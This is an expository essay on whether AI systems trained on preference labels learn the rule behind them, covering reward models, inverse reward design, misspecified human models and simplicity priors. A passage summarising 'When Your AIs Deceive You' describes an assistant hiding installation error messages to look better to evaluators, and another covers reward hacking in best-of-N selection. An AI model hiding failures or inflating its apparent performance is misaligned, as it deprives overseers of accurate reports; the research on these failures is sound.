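# Whether AI systems trained on case-by-case value labels learn the rule behind them

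## Case-by-case labels and the rule that may lie behind them

Developers can convey what an AI system should value in two broad ways. They can write down principles, for instance in a model specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave and that some developers call a constitution. Or they can ask people to judge particular cases and train the system on those judgments. Each judgment is an instance label, such as "acceptable", "not acceptable" or "the first answer is better", given without a reason.

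Case-by-case labels may all follow from a compact principle or scoring function that nobody wrote down, called the generating rule. A system can reproduce the labels without having learned that rule. It may have memorized each case, or it may have learned a shortcut, a different and simple rule that also fits the training labels, such as "longer answers are better". These possibilities lead to different outputs only on unlabelled cases, which are most of the cases a system handles in use.

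Courts also have to infer rules from individual cases. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares training AI models with adjudication and points out that a precedent works both as an example and as a rule for later cases. When past decisions support several possible rules equally well, a judge chooses among them by appeal to justice, policy or principle. Judges also publish their reasons, which later judges can use, whereas Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) stress in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a preference dataset holds the choices without the rationale.

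### Why people label cases

The method in its modern form goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their examples were a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Nobody knows how to write either goal as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple attempt will often produce behaviour that fits the formula but isn't what the person wanted. People can recognise the right behaviour when they see it, so the researchers showed them pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average, and about an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. In some domains people also found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a similar reason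 for using the method with language models, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

Moral psychology offers more direct evidence that people can judge by a principle they can't state. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, gave 332 volunteers pairs of life-and-death dilemmas that differed in a single factor: action or omission, harm as a means or as a side effect, physical contact or none. Average ratings differed in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs, and the difference was significant in 17. When asked to justify their verdicts, people gave a reason that accounted for them in 81% of cases for action versus omission and 60% for physical contact, but only 32% for means versus side effect. Some denied seeing any moral difference between two cases they had just rated differently.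 Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, found the same gap for means and side effects in a larger web sample. *Just wrong?* reports that people in Chinese, Indian and mainly Middle Eastern and North African samples also hold moral verdicts they can't justify.

If this carries over to AI training, labels can reflect principles that the labellers could not have written into a specification. But changing a harm from a side effect to a means moved the average rating by a modest 0.24 to 1.12 points on a seven-point scale, so one person's label is noisy evidence of the principle. The dilemmas were also deliberately artificial.

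Some researchers have concluded that cases should have a formal role of their own. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposes a library of judged cases to complement written constitutions. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) counts the common practice of training a classifier on human annotations as a way of grounding decisions in cases.

### A reply with three features

A small example makes the possibilities concrete. Suppose an assistant's replies differ in three yes/no features: the reply shares a private fact about someone (S), that person gave consent (C), the reply is long (L). Write a reply as three digits in that order, so that (1,0,1) is a long reply that shares a private fact without consent. The generating rule is "bad if and only if S without C". Labellers see four of the eight possible kinds of reply:

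- (1,0,1): bad
- (1,1,0): acceptable
- (0,0,0): acceptable
- (0,1,0): acceptable

The only long reply in the set happens to be the only bad one, so the shortcut "long is bad" fits all four labels just as well as the rule that generated them. The shortcut and the rule give different labels only among the four kinds of reply outside the set.

| Unlabelled reply | Look-up table | Nearest-case learner | Shortcut "long is bad" | Generating rule |
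|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | no verdict | acceptable, 2 votes to 1 | acceptable | bad |
| (1,1,1) | no verdict | tie | bad | acceptable |
| (0,0,1) | no verdict | tie | bad | acceptable |
| (0,1,1) | no verdict | acceptable | bad | acceptable |

A look-up table stores each labelled case and has no output for any other. The nearest-case learner is the simplest form of case-based (or exemplar-based) generalisation, which judges a new case by its similarity to stored ones. Here similarity is the number of matching features. The short leak (1,0,0) is one feature away from one bad case and two acceptable ones, so the vote wrongly labels it acceptable. The long reply with consent (1,1,1) is equally close to one bad case and one acceptable case, so the vote is tied.

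Those results depend on giving every feature the same weight. If length has the least weight, the closest stored case to (1,0,0) is the long leak, and the closest to (1,1,1) is the short reply with consent, so the learner agrees with the generating rule on both. If length has the most weight, the learner agrees with the shortcut on both. With the right similarity measure, a learner that compares stored cases can give many of the same answers as one that follows a rule, which is part of why experiments that try to distinguish the two need careful design.

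A learner that generalises by rule judges a new case by the few features the rule mentions, whatever else the case resembles. The shortcut and the generating rule both work this way, but they give different verdicts on all four unlabelled replies. So evidence that a learner follows a rule does not show that it follows the right one. The labels also allow other candidates. Each unlabelled reply can be judged either way, so 16 complete sets of verdicts agree with the labels. Clifford and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in real preference data, where different procedures for extracting written principles from a dataset can produce lists that reconstruct its labels equally well but differ substantially in content. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found several shortcuts in trained systems, including length.

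### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry formula

For language models, most instance labels are comparisons. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer the labeller preferred. Developers use these pairs to build a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They usually take an existing language model, add a small final layer that outputs one number, and fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples). Reinforcement learning then adjusts a second language model so that its answers earn high scores.

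The link between scores and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which also resembles the way chess ratings predict the outcome of a game. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs, where r is the network's score and σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each option a 0.50 probability of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scored option a probability of 0.88. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change these probabilities. For that reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model partly by its accuracy on held-out cases, which developers keep out of training to test what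 the model learned, and not treating its raw scores as absolute values.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, it still uses a reward difference, but an implicit one that replaces the reward model's. A developer can also put labelled examples in the prompt and rely on in-context learning, in which the model picks up a pattern from them with no change to its weights.

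The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that a single scoring function underlies all the labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes the assumptions in detail. Every answer has a fixed true value. A labeller comparing two answers sees each one's value with a personal bias added, and picks the answer that then looks better. The difference between the two biases is drawn afresh from a logistic distribution for each comparison. Under these assumptions, all disagreement among labellers is noise around a common standard.

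Real preference labels may not fit any single scoring function. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that a scoring function exists only if each answer can be assigned a positive number so that the odds of one answer beating another, for any pair compared, equal the ratio of their numbers. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 4 to 1. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that this condition generally fails when people attend more carefully to some comparisons than to others. When a developer pools labels from people who want different things, the resulting score also partly reflects how the developer sampled and combined them. Pukdee and colleagues show that training still converges on the closest available scoring function when no exact one exists, so the existence of a trained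 reward model is no evidence that the labellers shared a standard.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a further assumption, that preferences are independent across pairs. But the labels are independent only given the scoring function. For example, one candidate function for the three-feature replies gives −2 to any reply that shares a private fact without consent and 0 to the rest, while another gives −2 to any long reply and 0 to the rest. They predict the same probabilities for every pair of labelled kinds. For (1,1,1) against (1,0,0), the privacy score predicts that the first wins with probability 0.88, and the length score predicts 0.12. Someone who thinks the two functions are equally likely starts with a probability of 0.50 that (1,1,1) wins. After one labeller prefers (1,1,1), the probability that the privacy score is correct rises to 0.88, and the probability that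 the next labeller makes the same choice rises to 0.79. One label carries information about another because both may come from the same function, and without that dependence no number of labels could provide information about a new case.

Even the qualified assumption is doubtful in practice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that people's preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row.

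### Fitting the formula by storing cases

A single scoring function r can be any assignment of numbers to answers, including a long list with no pattern, so it need not be a compact rule.

Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the formula. A public ranking of chatbots fitted 130 scores to more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot appeared in over 26,000 comparisons, enough to estimate its score precisely. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, which gives N/2 comparisons for N answers. A learner with a separate score for each answer can then give every winner +5 and every loser −5. It assigns each training label a probability above 0.999 and satisfies the formula almost perfectly, but it cannot score a new answer. A reward model can, because its scores depend on features of the text, so similar answers get related scores. The formula does not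 determine which features the model uses.

Networks have ample capacity to memorize the labels case by case. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that GPT-style models can hold about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the capacity of adapters, the small sets of extra weights that developers often train on top of a frozen model. An adapter with 550,000 parameters stored about 1.2 million bits, or 2.2 per parameter. A yes/no label carries at most one bit, so the larger of the two preference datasets that Verhoeven and colleagues studied, with 137,000 pairs, has at most 137,000 bits of labels. The comparison is rough because Tan and colleagues tested random strings rather than labels, but the adapter stored almost nine times that amount.

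A network with room to memorise its training data can still learn the underlying rule straight away. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise, which would be a problem for preference data if it were always true. But in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small networks on division modulo a prime number, with half of all the problems held out, and some generalised at once despite having capacity to spare. They propose that the outcome depends on whether a network generalises faster than it memorises. To compare the two, they timed how long a network takes to solve held-out problems and how long it takes to memorise random labels with the same information content. Networks generalised without delay when generalising was faster. Larger networks memorise faster, and beyond a certain size they memorised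 first and learned the rule later. However, modular division has an exact rule and clean labels, and human preferences may have neither.

Developers train reward models in ways meant to limit memorisation. Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the comparisons for each of their reward predictors and tuned the training so that the loss on those comparisons stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Developers now usually train reward models on a single pass through the data.

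### Four senses of "it learned the rule"

In the weakest sense, a learner has learned the rule if it is right on similar held-out cases. Real replies differ in many details besides S, C and L, so a tester can easily collect new replies of the four labelled kinds. A look-up table fails on them because it has never stored those exact texts, while the shortcut "long is bad" gets every one right. Held-out accuracy can therefore rule out pure storage, but when the test cases come from the same source as the training cases, it can't distinguish the generating rule from a shortcut that gives the same answers on those cases.

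In a more demanding sense, a learner has learned the rule if it is right on replies where the rival hypotheses disagree, such as (1,0,0) and (1,1,1). Cushman and colleagues built their dilemmas on this principle, varying one factor and holding the rest constant. But a tester has to think of a rival hypothesis before testing for it, and someone who checks for length may never check for a polite tone.

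People also use "having the rule" to mean being able to state it, which is different from judging by it. Hauser and colleagues distinguish operative principles, which guide a person's judgements, from expressed principles, which the person offers as justification, and their subjects often judged by principles they did not offer as justification. Even a correct statement of the rule can leave verdicts undecided. Clifford and colleagues applied the same list of principles in two ways, by prompting a language model with the list and by taking a majority vote over the separate principles, and the two methods agreed on only 73% of comparisons.

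In the last sense, which concerns mechanism, a learner has learned the rule if it has an internal variable that stands for "S without C" and that variable determines its verdicts. Behaviour alone can't establish this, because a learner that had stored a label for each of the eight feature combinations would pass every test on those features without such a variable. Cushman and colleagues say that their use of "principle" assumes nothing about the psychological mechanism. Researchers can look inside a neural network, but finding the variable there isn't enough, because the network's output may not depend on it. They also have to change the variable and see whether the verdict changes.

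## Reading a specification as evidence of what was meant: inverse reward design

A system can optimise a person's instructions as written, or it can treat them as evidence of what the person wanted. The two approaches differ mainly in situations the person never considered, which is also where a shortcut and the rule behind the labels tend to lead to different verdicts. Robotics researchers have worked out the mathematics of the second approach in most detail. In their work, the specification is usually a reward function, a formula that assigns a number to each thing a robot might do.

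*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that designers write such formulas with particular situations in mind. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards quick arrival and penalises grass. She doesn't expect lava and leaves it out, so a robot that maximises her formula may drive into it. Her formula is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward she intended. Inverse reward design (IRD) is the problem of inferring the true reward from the proxy and the environment for which Alice wrote it.

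### From one proxy to many possible true rewards

The method needs the proxy, a model of the design environment, and a set of possible true rewards. It also needs the set of proxies Alice could have written and a model of how the robot would behave under each. Every reward is a weighted sum of features. The reward of a trajectory ξ is w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists the trajectory's features, such as its length and the number of steps on grass, and w lists their weights.

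The central assumption is that Alice chose a proxy that makes the robot behave well in the design environment, where "well" means according to the true reward. She may make mistakes, so better proxies are only more probable:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃)

Here w̃ and w\* are the proxy weights and the true weights, M̃ is the design environment, and φ̃ is the average feature list of the robot's behaviour when it optimises the proxy there. β measures how good a designer Alice is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and the proxy carries no information. At β = 1 she is about 7.4 times as likely to pick a proxy whose behaviour earns 2 more units of true reward.

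Bayes' rule turns this around and gives a posterior, the updated probability of each candidate w for the true weights:

P(w\* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before the robot sees the proxy. Z(w) is the integral of exp(β w·φ̃) over all the proxies Alice could have written, each with its own φ̃. Without Z(w), a candidate that gave a high reward to every trajectory would fit any proxy. Dividing by Z(w) measures how good this proxy's behaviour is compared with the behaviour the other proxies would have produced.

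Z(w) is hard to compute because the set of proxies may be infinite, and finding φ̃ for even one of them means solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One samples a finite set of proxies, plans once for each, and adds up the results. It worked better when the sum also included the optimal behaviour for the candidate w itself. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that this is because that behaviour supplies the largest term, which dominates a sum of exponentials.

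The other approximation integrates over trajectories instead of proxies, using a formula from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The robot computes how it would act in the design environment if it optimized the proxy, then treats the result as β demonstrations by Alice. Under this approximation, a written reward function that looks like a general rule carries only as much information as a batch of good examples from the setting its author had in mind.

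### Why the lava weight stays uncertain

Suppose the candidates for the true reward differ only in whether they give a step on lava a weight of −10, 0 or +10. The design environment has no lava, so every trajectory there has a lava count of zero, and the lava weight multiplies zero in w·φ̃ and in every term of Z(w). The proxy is therefore equally likely under all three candidates, and their relative probabilities remain the same as in the prior.

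Suppose the robot is now on a map where the direct route to the target takes four steps, one of them on lava, and a detour takes eight. Each step adds −1 to the reward. If the three weights are equally likely, the average reward is −4 for the direct route and −8 for the detour, leaving out the arrival bonus, which is the same for both. A robot that maximises average reward therefore crosses the lava, even though it is uncertain about the weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample weights from the posterior, find each trajectory's lowest reward under those weights, and choose the trajectory for which it is highest. The lowest reward is −14 for the direct route and −8 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

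*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) acknowledges that the same caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. And because the posterior for lava equals the prior, the robot's behavior depends heavily on the prior. If unfamiliar terrain were almost certainly harmless under the prior, the robot would cross the lava. One of the paper's NIPS reviewers asks what to do about the prior and supposes that there is no universal answer.

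In the three-feature example, the privacy score and the length score fit the four labelled kinds of reply equally well. A cautious assistant that keeps both would choose a short reply without private facts, which neither score penalises. If it had to choose between a long reply that shares a fact with consent and a short one that shares it without consent, each would have a worst case of −2, and caution would not help it choose. Keeping both scores avoids committing to the wrong rule, but the assistant would need another label to find the right one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential.

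### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared how often the robot's route crossed lava under both versions of IRD and when the robot optimised the proxy literally.

In two simple conditions, the robot was given an indicator for each terrain. One condition reproduced Alice's problem. In the other, two sensors always agreed during training, but at test time one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. This second condition resembles the problem of shortcuts, because a reward based on either sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training. The IRD robot therefore treated both rewards as possible and headed for a target on which the sensors agreed. IRD reduced lava crossings in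 both conditions.

Two harder conditions replaced the indicators with 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended values were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the first condition, the researchers fitted a linear reward directly to the 50 numbers, using 1,000 sampled cells, and the IRD robot still avoided lava, although nobody had built a lava feature. In the second, they first ran each cell through a classifier that distinguished only dirt, grass and target, and every method did much worse. The classifier could label lava as a target, and the reward inference then had to work from that output.

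The planner was much more robust when it took the worst case separately at each step than when it took it once for the whole route, probably because a single sampled reward rarely contains the worst case for every terrain. Worst-case rewards also need a common reference point, and the average features of the training behaviour worked best.

The evidence is limited here because none of these tests used a reward designed by a person. One reviewer called the environments toys and wanted to see a real task with a reward supplied by a human.

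### A separate reward for each environment

People did write the rewards in a follow-up study, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018). Of the studies in this line of work, it is also the closest match to specifying values case by case. Designers usually look for one reward that works in every training environment, and often find that a change that fixes the behaviour in one environment breaks it in another. Ratner and colleagues let designers write a different reward for each environment and had the system infer a common one.

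If θ̃₁ to θ̃ₙ are the proxies, M₁ to Mₙ the environments and θ a candidate for the common reward, then

P(θ | all proxies and environments) ∝ P(θ) × P(θ̃₁ | θ, M₁) × … × P(θ̃ₙ | θ, Mₙ)

Each factor has the same form as in IRD, with P(θ̃ᵢ | θ, Mᵢ) proportional to exp(β R(ξᵢ; θ)), where ξᵢ is the best trajectory in Mᵢ according to θ̃ᵢ, and R is its reward according to θ. Two proxies with different weights can still support the same θ, because the likelihood depends only on the behaviour they produce. Multiplying the factors assumes that the designer writes each proxy from the true reward and that proxy's own environment, without regard to the other proxies.

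For example, suppose a robot arm's true reward might penalise closeness to both people and vases, to people only, or to vases only. In an environment with a person and no vase, the designer writes a reward that keeps the arm away from the person. This proxy has probability 0.6 under each of the two candidates that protect people and 0.1 under the vases-only candidate. In an environment with only a vase, the designer writes a reward that keeps the arm away from the vase, which has probability 0.6 under each of the two candidates that protect vases and 0.1 under the people-only candidate. Multiplying the probabilities from the two environments gives 0.36 for the candidate that protects both and 0.06 for each of the others. With equal priors, the candidate that protects both therefore has a probability of 0.75, although the designer never wrote a reward that protected both.

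Ratner and colleagues ran two main user studies, and each participant tried both separate and joint design. In one study, 30 people used sliders to set the weights for five grid worlds. In the other, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm that moved near a person, a vase and a table. Across the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time on average and people rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. Regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, was 69.8% lower in new environments. Some of that reduction might have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from splitting up the task, so the researchers also applied IRD to the single joint reward. This lowered regret for the joint reward, but separate design still did significantly better.

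Further experiments, with 80 participants each, varied the conditions. Separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two, or with all five, the two methods performed about the same. People took longer on environments where few rewards produced the desired behaviour, but these environments led to lower regret because a correct answer there rules out more alternatives. The same should hold for instance labels, where a case that every plausible rule would label correctly is easy to judge but teaches the learner little.

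However, to control for differences in how people interpreted the task, the researchers showed participants the trajectory that a hidden true reward produced and asked them to match it. The participants' separate answers therefore had a common reward behind them by design, and didn't express values of their own. If a person's separate judgements had no common source, the formula would still return a posterior over the candidates, with most of the probability on whichever fitted least badly.

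### Labels, demonstrations and written rewards as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that both methods belong to a larger family. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice c from a set of options C. A grounding function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, and the person tends to choose the option whose behaviour has the higher reward:

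P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))), with the sum over every option c′ in C.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Written proxy | Every proxy the designer could have written | What the robot does under that proxy in the design environment |
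| Approval or disapproval | +1 or −1 | For +1, what the robot did; for −1, what the person expected it to do |
| Switching the robot off | Off, or no action | Stopping there, or carrying on |

With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry formula with β as an extra factor. The row for approval and disapproval is relevant to labels such as "acceptable". Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot relative to what they expected of it. If labellers do the same, they may approve a mediocre answer from a weak model and reject a better answer from a strong one while applying the same rule to both. A learner that treats the labels as absolute judgements would then try to fit a rule that accepts the worse answer and rejects the better one.

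Each kind of feedback has a likelihood, so a learner can combine different kinds by multiplying their likelihoods, provided they are independent given the reward. The learner can also choose which feedback to ask for next. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations gave the most information early on, and comparisons became more useful later for fine distinctions.

The options a person did not choose are also evidence of what they meant. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Usually nobody records those options, so the learner has to guess what they were.

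### Wrong models of the person

A robot that is wrong about which options a person considered can infer the opposite of what the person wants. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys the more expensive of two packets of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. In one of their grid worlds, a simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a lava-free route that ended elsewhere, and it learned a badly wrong reward.

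Some of these errors do no harm. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set of options and mistakes in both directions are equally likely. The worst results came when the person's set lacked the best option and the two sets only partly overlapped. Preference pairs avoid much of this problem because the labeller sees both answers, though a labeller who skims may compare only parts of them.

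Labellers may also choose what to show in order to teach. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches someone walk and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, an ordinary walker takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts at 50% and sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes an ordinary walker, the probability that grass is allowed falls to one third. If it assumes a teacher, the probability falls to zero, even though grass may be allowed.

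Milli and Dragan prove that in any task where the person and the robot share a payoff, mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person works at least as well as mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher. They then used demonstrations from 60 people, some of whom were told to teach. Even with the people who were trying to teach, the robot that assumed ordinary behaviour did at least as well as the one that assumed teaching, although the difference was not significant. They also found that a model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately can lead to worse inferences about what they want.

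Systematic bias is harder to handle than noise, and IRD's model of the designer covers only noise. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person who heads for a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. Under the standard model, this behavior is evidence that the distant reward isn't much larger. In simulations, biases impaired the robot's inference far more when it wrongly assumed the standard model than when its model included them.

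How accurate the model of the person has to be depends on the kind of error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But their construction is adversarial, because it alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset. Under a smoothness condition (strong log-concavity), the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the average error in the human model. Roughly, this condition means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. The paper's experiments with simulated biases and real demonstrations support the more optimistic result. However, the theorem assumes that the data single out one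 best-fitting reward, and a small set of instance labels often doesn't.

### What the hypotheses and the evaluator leave out

Bayesian inference can only redistribute probability among the candidates it starts with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if Lavaland described terrain by its red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would come close to the true reward. The three-feature replies have the same problem. No weighted sum of S, C and L gives −2 to a private fact shared without consent and 0 to everything else. To cancel the penalty for sharing when there is consent, the sum must include a bonus for consent, which then also applies to replies that share nothing private. Adding the combined feature "S without C" solves this, but someone has to think of it. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation shows that a robot whose model of preferences omits properties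 the person cares about can keep choosing suboptimal actions no matter how long it watches the person.

Evaluators can also lack information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. The evaluator sees only the log, forms a belief about what happened, and prefers whichever log suggests the better outcome. Suppose a failed installation is worth −4 and an untouched system 0, and an evaluator who sees a clean log thinks there is a 75% chance that the system is untouched and a 25% chance that the installation failed. A hidden failure then looks worth −1 and a visible one −4. With β = 1, the evaluator prefers the hidden failure with probability 0.95.

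A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything will infer a reward for what looks good. Lang and colleagues prove that when this makes the resulting behaviour suboptimal, the system inflates its apparent performance, sacrifices some true reward to make a good impression, or does both. If the learner knows how the evaluator forms beliefs, it can sometimes recover the true values, but in other cases several sets of values remain possible even with unlimited comparisons. The learner also can't learn its model of the person from the same choices alone, because without further assumptions those choices don't separate what people want from their biases.

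### Caution with language-model rewards

Recent work has applied the cautious side of these ideas to language models. A reward model trained on preference labels is itself a proxy, and it is commonly used to pick the highest-scoring of N generated answers. As N grows, the chosen answer is more likely to be one that the reward model overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which cites IRD, proves that this kind of failure is inevitable in its framework and proposes tuning the selection method to hedge against it.

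*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalises uncertainty by replacing each score with r̂ − λα, where r̂ is the reward model's score, α is the score's uncertainty and λ sets how cautious to be. With λ = 1, an answer with a score of 5 and an uncertainty of 3 ranks below one with a score of 4 and an uncertainty of 0.5. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives a similar lower bound for labels from a varied group of people, and proves that the loss from choosing by this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) has the closest parallel to Lavaland's planner, an analysis of training against the worst reward within a confidence set around the best-fitting one. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing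 the single score with a distribution over rewards.

These methods estimate uncertainty from the preference data or from how unfamiliar an answer is, while IRD derives it from a model of why a designer chose one proxy over others for a particular environment. The practical difference may be small when an answer is unlike anything in the training data, but it could matter more when reward models have learned a shortcut. If several reward models have all learned "long is bad", they will all score long answers low, so a measure of uncertainty based on their disagreement would miss the error.

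A language model could also make the inference itself. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) treats a prompt as evidence about a hidden task and, when several tasks fit the prompt, has the system average over them. According to *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), pretrained models often fail to infer a user's hidden preferences, and ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers gives suboptimal results. Fine-tuning designed to teach Bayesian behaviour can make a model's choices match those of a Bayesian decision maker. But many beliefs lead to the same choice, so a model can match those choices without holding the same beliefs about what the user wants.

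## Simplicity: when a rule is cheaper than a list of cases

When several rules fit the same instance labels, a learner needs another basis for choosing between them. A common choice is a simplicity prior, a starting preference for hypotheses with shorter descriptions. The minimum description length (MDL) principle makes this preference precise by measuring both a rule and its mistakes in bits. Grünwald (2004) explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible. For example, a one-line program can print 0001 repeated 2,500 times, but a record of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

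### The rule, then its exceptions

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the same 1,000 cases, and the sender has to transmit a yes/no label for each. Sending the labels one by one, as a look-up table, takes 1,000 bits. The sender can also transmit a rule and then correct it wherever it gives the wrong label. This is a two-part code, and its length is

L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis H, and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data D once the receiver has H. MDL picks the hypothesis with the smallest total.

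Suppose a rule takes 60 bits to state and is wrong in 5% of cases. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p, so each exception takes 4.32 bits and each case that follows the rule takes 0.07. The average is 0.286 bits per case, or 286 bits for all 1,000 cases.

| Description | Rule | Labels or exceptions | Total for 1,000 labels | Beats the table from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
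| Look-up table | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
| 60-bit rule, 5% exceptions | 60 | 286 | 346 | 85 labels |
| 60-bit rule, 30% exceptions | 60 | 881 | 941 | 506 labels |

With 5% exceptions, the rule saves 0.714 bits per label, so the savings offset the 60 bits needed to state the rule after about 84 labels. With 30% exceptions, it saves only 0.119 bits per label and needs about six times as many labels. With fewer labels than that, the table is the shorter description even if the labels come from the rule.

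The figures assume that half the labels are "acceptable", that the exceptions follow no pattern, and that both sides already know the exception rate (sending the exact number of exceptions would add about 10 bits). The first assumption matters most. If 90% of the labels were "acceptable", an efficient table would take only 469 bits. The rule with 5% exceptions would then need 329 labels to be shorter than the table, and the rule with 30% exceptions would never be shorter, because always answering "acceptable" makes fewer mistakes.

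Code lengths also correspond to probabilities. A hypothesis that takes L bits to state has a prior probability of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves that prior. The hypothesis with the shortest total code length has the highest posterior probability.

### Random networks and simple functions

Nobody programs a neural network to count bits, but there is evidence that networks favour simple functions before any training. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output. It has 128 possible inputs, and so 2^128 possible functions, each a complete set of verdicts. They drew the network's weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. With no bias, they would almost never have seen the same function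 twice. In fact some functions came up again and again, and all of the frequent ones had outputs that compress well. By extrapolating from the sample, they estimated that the probabilities of different functions span 39 orders of magnitude. The pattern fits an upper bound from algorithmic information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function.

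A bias toward simple functions has to be very strong to help, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested how strong it has to be. They varied the bias by changing the spread of the initial weights, trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the rest. About 2^64 functions fit the training inputs perfectly, and picking one of them at random does no better than chance on the rest. In a network with the usual strong bias, the probability of each function falls with complexity roughly as fast as the number of functions grows, and this network generalised well when the target was simple. A network with a weaker bias did much worse, although its simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average one. Neither network did well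 on complex targets.

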